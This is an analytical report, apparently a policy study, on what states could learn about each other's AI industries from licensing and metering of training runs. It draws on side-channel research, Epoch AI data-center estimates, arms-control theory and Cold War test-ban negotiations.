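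Readings this fast let an analyst see the parts of a single training step. The weight update stands out most, because the chip is then mainly moving data in and out of memory and draws less power. Inference has no weight update. But most of the useful signal was at frequencies far below the highest the probe could record. Gargiulo and Kulp found that accuracy hardly changed when they kept only one reading in 256, or about 39,000 a second, so a verifier that wanted only to recognize training would have little reason to keep the rest.

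All the recordings came from one chip, so they don't show how well the method works on other hardware or on jobs that run across many chips. Gargiulo and Kulp also note that a verifier would need physical access to the machines and probably someone on site continuously. They didn't try to identify which model was running.

All these methods become less reliable when an operator disguises training. In the hardest cases that Rahman and Tajdari tested, accuracy on unfamiliar disguises fell to between 43% and 87%.

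### From the type of work to the model itself

Rahman and Tajdari describe their readings as "content-agnostic" and "privacy-preserving" because the monitoring program never has access to the weights, the training data or the developer's settings. But an analyst may still be able to infer something about the model from the readings. Power and temperature, two of the nine readings, were enough to do this in another experiment.

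Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Energon*, recorded power and temperature about seven times a second while a chip ran small language and vision models. They did this without special access to the machine, using readings that Nvidia's software gives to ordinary users. From two-minute recordings, their program identified a language model's family with 95% accuracy and a vision model's with about 91%. It could also determine a model's number of layers (successive stages of computation) and attention heads (parallel units within a layer). Nvidia responded that users with sensitive work should turn telemetry off.

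This doesn't show that a rival could work out the design of an unknown frontier model. Chaudhuri and colleagues had recordings of every candidate design in advance, so their program only had to choose among them. They used publicly available language models with around 3 billion parameters at most, each running inference on a single chip. A frontier model in training would be spread over thousands of chips, and a monitoring scheme might take readings only once a second. But a state with similar chips could build its own library of recordings from designs it suspected its rival of using. The readings might then help it confirm or reject a guess, even if they couldn't reveal a design nobody had thought of.

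Researchers have recovered more with sensors closer to the chip. The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes an experiment on a specialized AI chip that identified the types of layer in a model from its power use and electromagnetic emissions, physical traces that security researchers call side channels. The experimenters could also count the layers in simpler models, but this was harder on hardware that performs many operations at once.

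In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) went further and recovered some of the weights of a two-layer image network. The network ran on a small Nvidia computer board, and they held the probe right next to the exposed chip. Copying a model with a trillion weights would be far harder. They also found that emissions from a graphics card running a language model carried some information a meter away, through glass, but they call this work exploratory.

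Gargiulo and Kulp cite two studies in which researchers reconstructed users' text from mixture-of-experts models. In these models the text affects which parts of the model process each token, so an observer who can follow those choices can work out much of what a user wrote. A monitoring scheme that revealed these choices would be a risk to the requesting state's developers and also to its companies' customers.

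These attacks have needed a sensor near the chip or access to the machine, so they provide little evidence of what a rival could learn from a meter at the building. They are more relevant to a probe like the one Gargiulo and Kulp tested, which would sit on a single chip's power cable and belong to the authorizing state. That state could also keep the recordings and analyze them again years later with better methods.

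## What can a rival infer about national strategy from a series of requests?

After two years of license requests and metering records, an authorizing state would have a detailed history of its rival's AI industry. Daley (2026) warned in *Proving the Negative* that even a narrow report of compliance could become evidence about a state's development schedule or its ability to mobilize computing power. Analysts would combine the records with satellite images, hiring, publications and movements of supplies. Nobody has tested inferences from such records, because no state has them for a rival. But researchers can work out what data each inference would need and how it might go wrong.

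### Development schedules and release dates

Suppose a developer files five requests over 15 months. As in the earlier example, each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second.

| Start | Chips | Days | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 20,000 | 25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| Month 3 | 100,000 | 100 | 3.5 × 10^26 |
| Month 8 | 50,000 | 30 | 5.2 × 10^25 |
| Month 13 | 20,000 | 25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
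| Month 15 | 200,000 | 100 | 6.9 × 10^26 |

The company releases a new model in month 10. An analyst might guess that the first request was for a small trial, the second for the main run and the third for later training to refine the model. The requests in months 13 and 15 look like the start of the same sequence. If the sequence repeats, the refinement will come around month 20 and the next release around month 22, so the authorizing state has seven months' notice.

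This forecast needs only the dates and sizes of the requests and one public release date, but it rests on a single complete cycle. It could be wrong if the main run fails, or if the company holds the finished model back for safety tests or uses it internally and never sells it. The forecast also depends on the agreement's threshold. If only runs above 10^26 FLOP needed a license, the rival would see the requests in months 3 and 15 but miss the three smaller ones, including the trials that give early warning of a main run. A lower threshold catches more of the dangerous runs but also reveals more of the schedule.

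If the authorizing state passed the forecast to its own companies, they could launch a competing model or cut prices a few weeks before the expected release date. Its intelligence agencies would know roughly when the weights would be finished and could focus on stealing them before the release. An error of a month or two in the forecast would matter less to the agencies, which prepare their access well in advance, than to a company planning a product launch.

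### Spare capacity and bottlenecks

To estimate how much computing power its rival holds in reserve, the authorizing state would need a chip registry as well as the requests. Suppose the registry lists a million chips. Licensed training uses 300,000, and daily meter readings suggest that serving customers uses another 500,000, so 200,000 appear to be spare.

That figure could be too high or too low. Some of the idle chips may be broken, waiting for network equipment or reserved for peak demand. But in an emergency, a government could order companies to stop serving customers, which would free far more than 200,000 chips. A past surge would be better evidence. If developers doubled their largest cluster within four months of a foreign competitor's surprise release, the authorizing state would learn how fast its rival can respond.

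*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes how Britain resisted arms inspections between the world wars, partly because they would have shown how far its stocks of war material had run down. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard". British ministers feared that if France found out, it would stop relying on Britain's promise to protect it from Germany. A state that had committed all its chips would have similar reasons for secrecy. Its rival would see that it couldn't respond quickly to a sudden expansion, and its allies might doubt any promise to share computing power.

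An analyst could look for bottlenecks by comparing the requests with the metering records. If four runs at one site each finish 12 days late while similar runs elsewhere finish on time, the site probably has a problem with its power or equipment. If the delays come every summer, cooling is a likely cause. If start dates slip across the country soon after a new chip arrives, some other component may be scarce. The analyst would need many runs to be confident, because a software fault or a deliberate pause can look the same as a hardware failure.

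The authorizing state could then restrict exports of the scarce component. It could also sabotage a site that breaks down often, where one more failure would arouse less suspicion.

China collects this kind of information when it licenses exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. ThePrint's *For rare earth trade, German firms are handing over secrets*, a Bloomberg report, describes rules that China introduced in April 2025 and tightened that October. China asks applicants for manufacturing diagrams and customer details, and sometimes for three years of past and three years of projected production. The answers could show Beijing which German firms have only one Chinese supplier or low stocks. The German embassy also gave China a list of priority cases to speed up approvals, which revealed more about Germany's economic chokepoints. A government that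 asked its rival to approve one training run ahead of the others would reveal its priorities in the same way.

The report relies heavily on unnamed sources. It describes what Beijing could do with the answers but doesn't document a case of officials using them against a particular firm.

### National-security work and important sites

Daley lists facilities that support national-security work among the things a monitor might discover. To find them, an analyst could start with chips that have no apparent commercial use. Suppose a site has 150,000 registered chips, of which licensed runs use 100,000 and cloud customers use about 30,000. If the requesting state asks to exempt the other 20,000 from metering, its rival will suspect that a military or intelligence agency uses them. The rival could be wrong, since banks and drug companies also demand secrecy. It could also miss military work, because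 an army can use a commercial model through an ordinary cloud account.

Changes over time would reveal more about strategy than any single site. If identifiable government work grew from 5% to 20% of licensed computation in two years, the rival would conclude that the state was giving AI a larger role in defense. The rival might then increase its own military spending, even if most of the new work was for a health ministry.

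Scher and Thiergart recommend against putting AI data centers inside sensitive military facilities, because inspections or tracking of computation could expose other secrets there. But a separate data center for defense work would be easier for a rival to identify, and then to watch or infiltrate.

A rival can rank sites by importance more easily, because it needs only the location and size of each run. If one site hosted the two main runs in the table, it performed 92% of that developer's licensed computation. Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that a list of military bases to monitor is also a list of targets for a future war. Better monitoring technology can't remove this problem, because the monitor needs the same information that creates the danger.

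Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider the risk of declaring data center locations manageable. They regard these declarations as less sensitive than declarations of what the data centers do, because those would cover model weights and algorithms. They note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite a similar risk, and suggest that deterrence and physical protection could discourage attacks.

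Their argument is persuasive for fixed locations, many of which a rival could probably find anyway. A license request also reveals when a site will be doing its most valuable work. Sabotage on day 80 of a 100-day run could delay a new model by months if the developer had no other cluster to finish the run. The delay would be shorter if the developer had stored recent copies of the weights elsewhere and could find replacement chips. After the model's release, an attack on the site would destroy expensive equipment but leave the model intact. An open attack would also risk war, so in peacetime a rival would be more likely to use the information for espionage or deniable sabotage.

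### Questions and delays

Because it can veto training runs, the authorizing state doesn't have to wait for a pattern to become clear. If it suspects that a site has an unreliable power supply, it can withhold the next approval until it receives details of that supply. It can also ask every developer the same question and look for inconsistencies in their answers.

Baker and colleagues list steps a verifier could take when evidence is ambiguous. It could ask for clarification, investigate, demand more intrusive monitoring in a limited area, and finally demand temporary pauses of computing clusters or impose partial penalties. Each step could reasonably be used to settle a real suspicion, but a state that wants information has a reason to find the evidence ambiguous, and it would often have a genuine excuse. At the 0.1% daily false-alarm rate in Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, 50 data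 centers that did no training would produce about 18 false alarms a year, and each would justify more questions.

Applicants for Chinese rare-earth licenses have described this kind of questioning. The Tribune's *China demands sensitive business data for rare earth exports, raising global concern* reports that Andrea Pratesi told the Financial Times his company had submitted photographs and a video of its production line and its customers' names. An Asia Society commentary warned that such details, which can include chemical compositions and processing methods, might let a competitor copy a product.

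Questions also delay runs, and the authorizing state could learn from a history of requests which delays would hurt most. At the earlier assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, a 30-day delay would waste up to $288 million of computing for the 200,000-chip run in month 15 and up to $29 million for the 20,000-chip trial. The developer could reduce these losses by giving the chips other work. A delay just as a foreign competitor prepared to release its own model could cost the developer more in lost customers than in idle chips.

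Deadlines would help only partly. From September 2025, Chinese officials returned rare-earth applications more often with requests for extra information, a source told Reuters in a story NewsX ran as *China is making it harder to get rare earth magnet export licenses*. Another source said that approvals were taking longer but generally still arrived within the official limit of 45 working days. A survey of 22 companies that month, which ThePrint also reports, found that officials had approved only 19 of 141 applications. The companies expected 46 production shutdowns that month as a result. The sample is small and the firms have reason to complain, but the survey shows how disruptive the wait can be. People familiar with the talks also said that Beijing had offered to relax some limits if Germany loosened its own controls on high-tech exports. An authorizing state could likewise trade approvals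 for concessions unrelated to AI.

Under a mutual arrangement, the requesting state would also hold a veto and could retaliate, whereas Germany had little leverage. That should discourage both sides from abusing the process, though less so if only one side had an urgent run waiting for approval.

### When monitoring makes an agreement impossible

Political scientists Coe and Vaynman developed a theory of when states can agree to limit weapons. In their model, one state can secretly build up its arms, and the other can monitor it and respond with an arms race or war. In a licensing scheme, a large training run without a license would be the equivalent of a secret arms build-up.

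An agreement first has to make cheating unattractive. If the monitoring state relies on its own intelligence, the condition is

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here λ is the chance that cheating succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the monitoring state detects an attempt that hasn't succeeded yet. S is the value the deal creates by avoiding arming and conflict. G is how much better off the cheater would be after succeeding than after punishment, and k is the cost of the attempt. The discount factor δ, slightly below 1, reduces the value of anything that happens in the next period. The left side is the cheater's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain.

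A larger prize raises the detection probability needed to deter cheating. With δ = 0.95, λ = 0.1, S = 2 and k = 0.2, the monitoring state needs a detection probability of about 5% if G is 5 and about 33% if G is 10. A state that thought one secret training run could give its rival a lasting lead would therefore demand very good detection.

When the monitoring state's own intelligence can't detect violations well enough, the monitored state can admit inspectors or hand over records. The agreement must still meet a similar condition, now with the better detection that this access brings. But the access may also improve the monitoring state's prospects in an arms race or war, for example by showing it where its rival is weak. Beyond some point, the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping the agreement. Coe and Vaynman call this tension the transparency–security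 trade-off.

Let τ_min be the lowest detection probability that deters cheating, and τ_max the highest that the monitored state can safely allow. No agreement is possible if τ_min is greater than τ_max and the monitoring state's own intelligence gives it a lower chance of detection than τ_min. Suppose deterrence requires an 80% chance of detecting an unlicensed run, but access that gave more than a 60% chance would expose too much about sites and reserves. No number of inspections would then satisfy both sides.

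In the model, if monitoring exposed nothing of military value, the two sides would always reach an agreement, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the monitored state could allow enough access to make cheating pointless. On this theory, the main obstacle to agreement is the military information that honest monitoring reveals.

According to Coe and Vaynman, the trade-off is worse when the forbidden activity is small, quick or hard to tell from civilian work, and when the sites inspectors must visit contain other secrets. The naval treaties between the world wars succeeded because spies could count battleships under construction. Limits on air forces failed because aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, and because Britain, the United States and others thought inspections would reveal too much. Daley thinks AI training falls between the easy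 and hard cases. A training cluster is hard to hide, but it may serve commercial customers, researchers, intelligence agencies and the military.

Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on the interwar negotiations, the Cold War and Iraq after 1990, and found evidence in all three that policy makers worried about the trade-off. Three cases are too few to show how often the trade-off decides the outcome. Their model also assumes that the monitor never mistakes compliance for cheating. They say a modest rate of false alarms wouldn't change their conclusions, but a higher rate would make deals harder to sustain. This is a concern with the less accurate power meters, which could raise more false alarms.

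Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out the power to withhold approval. In the model, a state uses war or an arms race to exploit what it has learned. An authorizing state could also use the information to time its delays, harming its rival without leaving the agreement. This probably makes a licensing scheme harder to accept than their results alone suggest.

One proposal would give the monitoring to a third party, which would see everything and report only whether each state was complying. Both states would have to trust that the third party was honest and that the other's spies hadn't penetrated it. This arrangement fits a rule-based license better than a discretionary veto.

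### Daley's feedback loop

Daley applied this reasoning to an imagined US–Chinese agreement that required both states to declare large training runs in advance. A joint secretariat could monitor the runs but not veto them. He argued that even without a veto, attempts to fix one problem could make another worse.

A state that fears espionage restricts the data it provides, so its rival is less certain that it is complying. Better analysis, including by AI, lets the rival detect more from the same data, but the monitored state then finds it harder to predict what else the rival could work out, now or later from stored records. The monitored state therefore assumes the worst and restricts its data further, while its rival asks for more access. Politicians and agencies that oppose the agreement can point to the remaining doubt and demand a higher standard of proof, which requires more intrusive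 monitoring and increases the fear of espionage.

In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, Vaynman similarly expected AI monitoring to make arms control agreements less likely overall, even though AI can process more data faster. States would keep their algorithms secret, so the monitored side couldn't be sure what its rival was learning. She contrasted a human inspector, who may look anywhere and remember what he saw, with a fixed camera whose view and resolution both sides can agree on.

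This is a theoretical argument, and Daley gives no estimate of how strong the loop would be. Some restrictions would add little doubt, such as refusing to supply the fastest power readings, which Gargiulo and Kulp's program hardly needed to recognize training. The loop seems more likely to arise when a state withholds information about sites and purposes, because the facts that reassure the rival often also expose the state. Daley mainly proposes designing monitoring so that the inspected state can check what its rival has collected, though he expects this to slow the loop rather than end it.

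### When disclosure reassures

Secrecy can also make a rivalry more dangerous. If a state knows only that its rival has finished a data center for 200,000 chips, it may assume that a huge training run will start immediately, and begin an emergency program of its own. Records showing that half of the chips were serving customers would make that response harder to justify. If both states received such records, each could base its plans on the other's actual activity rather than on the worst case.

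Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out the possibility that monitoring exposes other facts that help the monitored state, because they assume the state would already have revealed any such facts. But a rival may not believe a government's claim that most of its chips are serving customers until trustworthy records support it.

According to Daley, this kind of warning is worth the secrets it reveals only if both states expect AI development to continue and neither believes that a small, temporary lead will become a lasting monopoly. Avoiding emergency responses to a surprise must also be worth more than concealment. If a large enough lead would be permanent, the leader has no reason to warn its rival, although the state that is behind would welcome the warning.

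The same record can therefore reassure or alarm a rival, depending on how the two governments expect the competition to unfold. The developer in the table doubled the size of its main run from month 3 to month 15. A rival that expects many more rounds of competition might see this as ordinary growth. One that thinks the next model could settle the contest might start its own emergency program or attack the site. Sastry and colleagues warn that leaks of sensitive information about computing could intensify a race. Expectations can also change while an agreement is in force, since each new model gives both governments new evidence of how much a lead matters.

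The case for reciprocal warning supports disclosure better than a veto. A state can warn its rival by declaring a run in advance and letting a monitor confirm what took place. If the rival must also approve the run, it can ask more questions and cause delays, but it learns little more about whether to be afraid. A veto needs a different justification, such as the belief that some training runs are too dangerous for anyone to carry out.

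## How much of this could the rival learn without the arrangement?

A state that requests a license loses secrecy only to the extent that the request adds to what its rival already knows. In the running example, the data center with 100,000 chips draws about 140 megawatts and probably has rows of cooling equipment outside. An analyst with no secret sources could learn a good deal about the building, but much less about the training run inside it.

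### How outsiders find and measure a data center

Epoch AI, a research group, keeps a public database of large AI data centers. According to its *Methodology*, analysts usually hear of a site through company announcements, news reports or social media, then look for it in satellite images. They can tell a data center from a warehouse by its cooling units, row of backup generators and nearby electrical substation. Local permits often list the number and power of the generators, and sometimes include blueprints and the owner's name.

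The cooling equipment also indicates the size of the site, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. The analysts count the cooling units and estimate the capacity of each from its type, its floor area and the number and width of its fans. They then calculate

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

IT power is the power available to the computing hardware alone, and the overhead allows for heat from other equipment. For a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, the method gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the capacity listed in a permit. For a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, it once gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The analysts had mistaken one type of cooler for another. Epoch thinks about 80% of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

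In early November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic, first with 1,037 megawatts of IT power, ahead of Colossus 2, the SpaceXAI site in Memphis, with 946. Later that month, Epoch AI ranked Elon Musk's Colossus 2 first with 1,246 megawatts and New Carlisle second, followed by OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas (824), Meta's Prometheus (676) and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta (636). These figures could be off by a factor of up to 1.4 in either direction, so the true order of the top three could easily be different.

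The database covers 99 sites, with an estimated 45% of the world's AI computing power, though the true share could be from 30% to 78%. Epoch mostly tracks sites that will have at least 100 megawatts of IT power when complete. The hypothetical data center would have about 100 to 120 megawatts, near the lower limit, and a run half that size might take place in a building that isn't in the database.

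Counting chips is harder than estimating power. Abilene has about a fifth less IT power than New Carlisle, but by Epoch's estimate it has about 25% more computing power, because its chips do more computing per watt. When the type of chip at a site is undisclosed, Epoch infers it from what the owner was buying about three months earlier. Those purchases are partly estimates too. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data center revenue, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) for chip ownership uses analysts' figures to divide that half among them. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* describes a worldwide total that Epoch built similarly from financial reports and analyst estimates. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100.) These methods are better for estimating a company's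 total holdings than for estimating what is in one building.

Even if an analyst knew the chip type at the hypothetical site, a 1.4-fold error in the power estimate would leave a range of 71,000 to 140,000 chips, while the license request would list 100,000.

### From the building to the training run

Even a perfect estimate of a data center's capacity wouldn't show what the chips were doing. Epoch AI notes that sites typically draw 60–80% of their capacity on average, and that companies can divide one site among many jobs and users. The user is often unknown too. Epoch's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site has 237 megawatts of IT power and four types of Google chip, but marks its guess that Google DeepMind uses them as "speculative".

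Suppose a foreign analyst suspects that a large run is about to start at the hypothetical site. The analyst thinks it will use between half and all of the chips for 60 to 120 days, at a utilization of 30–50%. With the range of chip counts above, the lowest combination is

71,000 × 0.5 × 10^15 × 0.3 × 5.2 × 10^6 ≈ 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP,

and the highest is

140,000 × 10^15 × 0.5 × 1.04 × 10^7 ≈ 7.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

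The true figure, 3.5 × 10^26, is inside a 13-fold range. The errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction, so the analyst could reasonably narrow the range somewhat. But most of the range comes from guesses about the training run rather than the building, and better satellites would do little to improve those guesses.

There is a similar gap in what the rival can learn about dates. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia building by building. In an image from 5 March 2026, one building still had a crane over it and no water vapor above its cooling towers. On 12 May its fans were turning and cars were parked in front, so Epoch concluded that the building was operating. Commercial images dated the opening to within about ten weeks, and a government that photographed the site more often could presumably do better. But neither set of images would show when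 a particular training run began, since the fans also turn when chips are answering customers' questions.

After a model's release, outsiders can sometimes estimate the total computation used to train it. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, on the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s. That is close to the size of the hypothetical run. But few such estimates exist for the closed models of 2026, because their developers publish neither model size nor training compute. An analyst could extrapolate from older models, since Epoch found that the compute behind frontier models was growing about fivefold a year. But the comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4.5 suggests that this kind of extrapolation can be badly wrong for a single model.

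Developers volunteer some of this information. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that also develops AI, has claimed that it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. A claim like this reveals the size of the model and the cluster, but only after the run is over and the company has something to advertise. A license request would give the rival similar facts months earlier, including for failed runs that no company would announce.

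### What intelligence agencies could add

Governments have sources that Epoch lacks. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists five methods that a state could use without its rival's cooperation. Such methods are known in arms control as national technical means. The state could take visual and infrared images, encourage whistleblowers, monitor energy use, study customs records for chip shipments, and look for large payments to chip makers.

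These methods are mostly good at finding infrastructure. Chips give off heat that is difficult to mask, and a sudden rise in chip imports could point to an undeclared cluster. Energy monitoring could reveal more about the run itself, because a state that stole data from its rival's electricity grid could convert a site's consumption into a rough FLOP total. Wasil and colleagues caution that such coarse figures may reveal only large violations. The total would also count electricity the site used for other purposes, in addition to the twofold uncertainty about energy per operation.

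Wasil and colleagues asked how to catch a state that hides its data centers, perhaps by disguising them as other facilities that use a lot of energy. A state that applies for a license isn't hiding the run, and it will usually name a large commercial site that its rival has already photographed. So the address on a license request usually tells the rival little, even if satellites might miss secret sites.

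Training spread over several sites is harder to recognize from outside, because satellite images of the sites don't show that they are all working on the same model. Scher and Thiergart warn that better methods will let many data centers act as one, which is among their reasons for tracking chips rather than searching for buildings. When the first gigawatt-scale sites were still under construction, Epoch expected, without much confidence, that most companies would keep each run in a single data center for the next two years. In a license request, the developer would have to list the sites together, and the rival would learn how the developer combines them, including whether its network can support training over long distances.

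*Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that a secret run spread over thousands of small sites would probably be discovered through missing chips, whistleblowers among its technicians, or inspections. Chip tracking and inspections need an agreement, so without one the rival would have to rely on whistleblowers and ordinary espionage. The argument summarizes research that MIRI had not yet published, and nobody has tested it against a real operation.

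Spies and hackers could in principle learn anything on the license request, and much more. A stolen planning document might contain the model's design as well as the run's start date. But Baker and colleagues describe the effectiveness of national intelligence in verifying AI agreements as "unclear", and they treat satellite images and open sources as supplements to more robust methods. There is no public evidence of how much American or Chinese agencies know about each other's training runs. A leaked transcript gives some idea of what an insider can provide. In it, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, discusses the company's computing infrastructure, training and use of Huawei's systems in unusual detail. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* compares his claims with technical papers and supply-chain data to see whether they are plausible. An agency would have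 to check stolen documents in the same way, and it couldn't count on getting a new one before every run, whereas a license scheme would provide the information on schedule.

### American and Chinese data centers

American sites are much easier to study. For Colossus 2, Epoch AI could draw on Musk's count of the chips, the Memphis utility's update on the site's power requests, the prospectus SpaceX filed before selling shares, and a report that Anthropic would use the site from June 2026. American companies also often announce sites before they build them. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts more than 350 campuses of over 100 megawatts announced worldwide since early 2021, and finds that North America had 80% of the planned power in the 2025 proposals.

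Only three of the 86 sites in Epoch's database in September were Chinese. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which maps the data, attributes this to what open sources can verify rather than to where companies are building. That is probably only part of the explanation. Stanford research found about ten times as many AI data centers in the United States as in China in 2025, according to a CNN report relayed in Antena 3's *China vrea să construiască cel mai mare centru de date din lume*. At that ratio, even if the other 83 sites had all been American, one would expect only about eight Chinese ones. The comparison is crude because the two counts define a data center differently, but it suggests that more than half of the expected Chinese sites were missing from the database. Epoch also accepts smaller sites outside the United States, which should have raised the Chinese number.

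Some of China's AI buildout is publicly visible, however. CNN reporters who visited Ulanqab, an Inner Mongolian city where nearly 90 data centers are planned, could read the names of Huawei and other companies on the buildings, although guards scanned workers' faces at the construction sites. Chinese officials also publish regional figures. OKDiario's *Bajo tierra, en cuevas, y entrenando también inteligencia artificial para robots* reports 66 computing projects at Horinger in June 2026 and cites the National Data Administration as saying that the country's official hubs hold over 80% of its specialized AI computing. The press sometimes learns of plans before construction starts, as it did with the one-gigawatt data center described in The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

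Outsiders could estimate the Horinger data center's power capacity more reliably than its chip count. The cooling equipment on four buildings implied 286 megawatts, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, while the substation could supply 304 and the backup generators 230. These three figures roughly agree. The chip count is less certain because Epoch AI inferred the chip type from Huawei's sales and assumed that the racks were about 76% full, the reported rate for the area. On 6 November, Epoch cut its count of Huawei's main chip at the site from 118,000 to 104,700, according to its *AI data centers updates*. A license request would have settled the chip count, which satellite images could not.

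The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that China has access to the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, about 1 million of them in foreign clouds, ServerNews reported. Satellites can find those data centers but can't identify the customers using them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that to enforce its existing policies, Washington needs a rule requiring cloud companies to know their customers, or something like it. A license request from a Chinese developer would name both the customer and the site. If it also named the type of chip, it could expose smuggled hardware, which the Institute for Progress includes in its estimate.

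On sites and chips, identical disclosure rules would probably reveal more new information about China than about the United States. How much more depends on what American intelligence already knows, which is surely more than a research group can learn from commercial images. On total compute, the United States would probably reveal more. DeepSeek and several other Chinese developers publish the size of their models and often the amount of training text, so anyone can estimate a model's training compute with C ≈ 6ND once it is out. OpenAI and its main American competitors keep those numbers secret for their best models. Which country a form favored would therefore depend on whether it required compute totals or sites and chip types, so both governments would have reason to argue over the fields before arguing over any ceiling.

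Neither side makes its future runs public, however much it discloses about a model after release. Each would therefore learn something new from the exact start date and planned size of the other's next run.

### When the rival already has the figure

A state still gives something away when it discloses a figure its rival has already estimated, because the rival learns which of its estimates and sources to trust. For the Abilene site, Epoch had six sources with figures for each building's total power ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and it chose 147 as the most trustworthy. If a license request gave the true figure, analysts could see which sources had been right and rely on those at other sites.

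Epoch reduced the largest errors in its cooling model partly by comparing the model's results with reference figures from known sites and adjusting it. An authorizing state that received exact power and chip figures for dozens of licensed sites could do the same, then apply the improved model to military data centers that never appear on a license request.

Human sources raise the stakes. Suppose the authorizing state has an agent at a rival developer, and thinks it equally likely that he has real access or is inventing his reports. With access, he would give the right number of chips 90% of the time, and without it he would guess correctly 20% of the time. If a license request matches his report, the probability that he has access becomes

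0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 82%.

A second independent match raises the probability to about 95%. If the first figure had been wrong, the probability would have fallen to 11%, and his handlers might have stopped relying on him. The matches would make them more confident in everything else he reported, such as the model's design or the company's military contracts.

This calculation assumes that the figures on the request are true. A requesting state could inflate them to mislead its rival, but metering would expose a large exaggeration, and the state could lose the license for making a false statement. The better the scheme verifies declarations, the more useful they become for testing spies. A state could limit this by reporting ranges, although even a range would rule out some of an unreliable agent's claims.

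The table compares what a capable outsider can already learn about a run at a large commercial site with what authorization would add.

| Item | What the rival can already learn | What authorization would add |
|---|---|---|
| Site | The location of most very large sites, more easily in the United States than in China | Which site will host the run, and which sites will work together |
| Power capacity | An estimate usually within a factor of 1.4 | An exact figure, which also improves estimates of other sites |
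| Chip count and type | A rough count, often with the type inferred from sales | The exact count and type, possibly including smuggled chips |
| Total compute | A range of perhaps tenfold before the run; better estimates for some models after release, but few for closed models of 2026 | One figure before the run, and a measured total afterwards |
| Start date | When a building began operating, to within weeks or months | The date of the run itself, in advance |
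| Workload | Signs that the chips are busy, but rarely what they are doing | A declaration that the job is training, with metering to check it |
| Purpose | Company statements and occasional leaks | An official answer before the run, though possibly a vague one |

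## What did nuclear arms control show about inspection and espionage?

The United States and the Soviet Union argued for much of the Cold War about what each side's inspectors could see on the other's territory. The same argument came up later over inspections at chemical plants and in Iraq.

### Three inspections or seven

In the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Each could detect the other's atmospheric tests from abroad, but a small underground test could look like an earthquake on a seismograph. The Americans wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors, and the Soviets suspected that the inspectors would spy.

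By 1963 the dispute had narrowed to how many inspections to allow each year. Moscow had offered three in August 1960, against an American suggestion of 20, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*. It withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". By February 1963 it would again consider two or three, and Washington had come down to seven. Each side's figure was a political judgment about how much doubt a government could accept. Daley points out that neither came from a technical expert.

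Neither three nor seven inspections a year guaranteed detection. Suppose seismographs recorded 50 ambiguous tremors in a year, one of them a secret test. Three inspections chosen at random would have a 6% chance of finding it, and seven would have a 14% chance. Inspectors would do better than that by choosing the most suspicious tremors. The quota mainly limited how much of the country they could see. Khrushchev often said that more than three inspections would amount to spying, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. A licensing agreement could similarly cap how many follow-up questions the authorizing state may ask each year.

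The Americans also offered safeguards. In his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), Kennedy said he would accept any reasonable precaution against inspectors spying on the way to a site, as long as they could confirm they were in the right place and move freely within a limited area. He conceded that a tremor might occur near a secret defense installation, but said only that the two sides could work something out. *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a press report from April 1963, described a Western offer to pool the inspections, believed to total 30 over seven years.

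None of this worked, and on 15 July 1963 Khrushchev told the American envoy Averell Harriman that he would no longer accept even one inspection. Harriman assured him that the United States did not intend to spy. Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev compared this assurance to a cat promising to eat only the mice and leave the bacon. When Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room with the cat, Khrushchev answered that it would eat the bacon as soon as the man turned his head.

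At the same meeting, however, Khrushchev offered to admit Western inspectors to railway junctions, airfields, ports and major roads, but not missile bases, to guard against a surprise attack, if the West admitted Soviet ones. He may have found these inspectors more acceptable because they would have stayed within zones agreed in advance, while a test-ban inspector could have gone wherever a tremor occurred. A state asked to license its training runs might make the same distinction and accept a fixed meter more readily than an open-ended right to ask questions.

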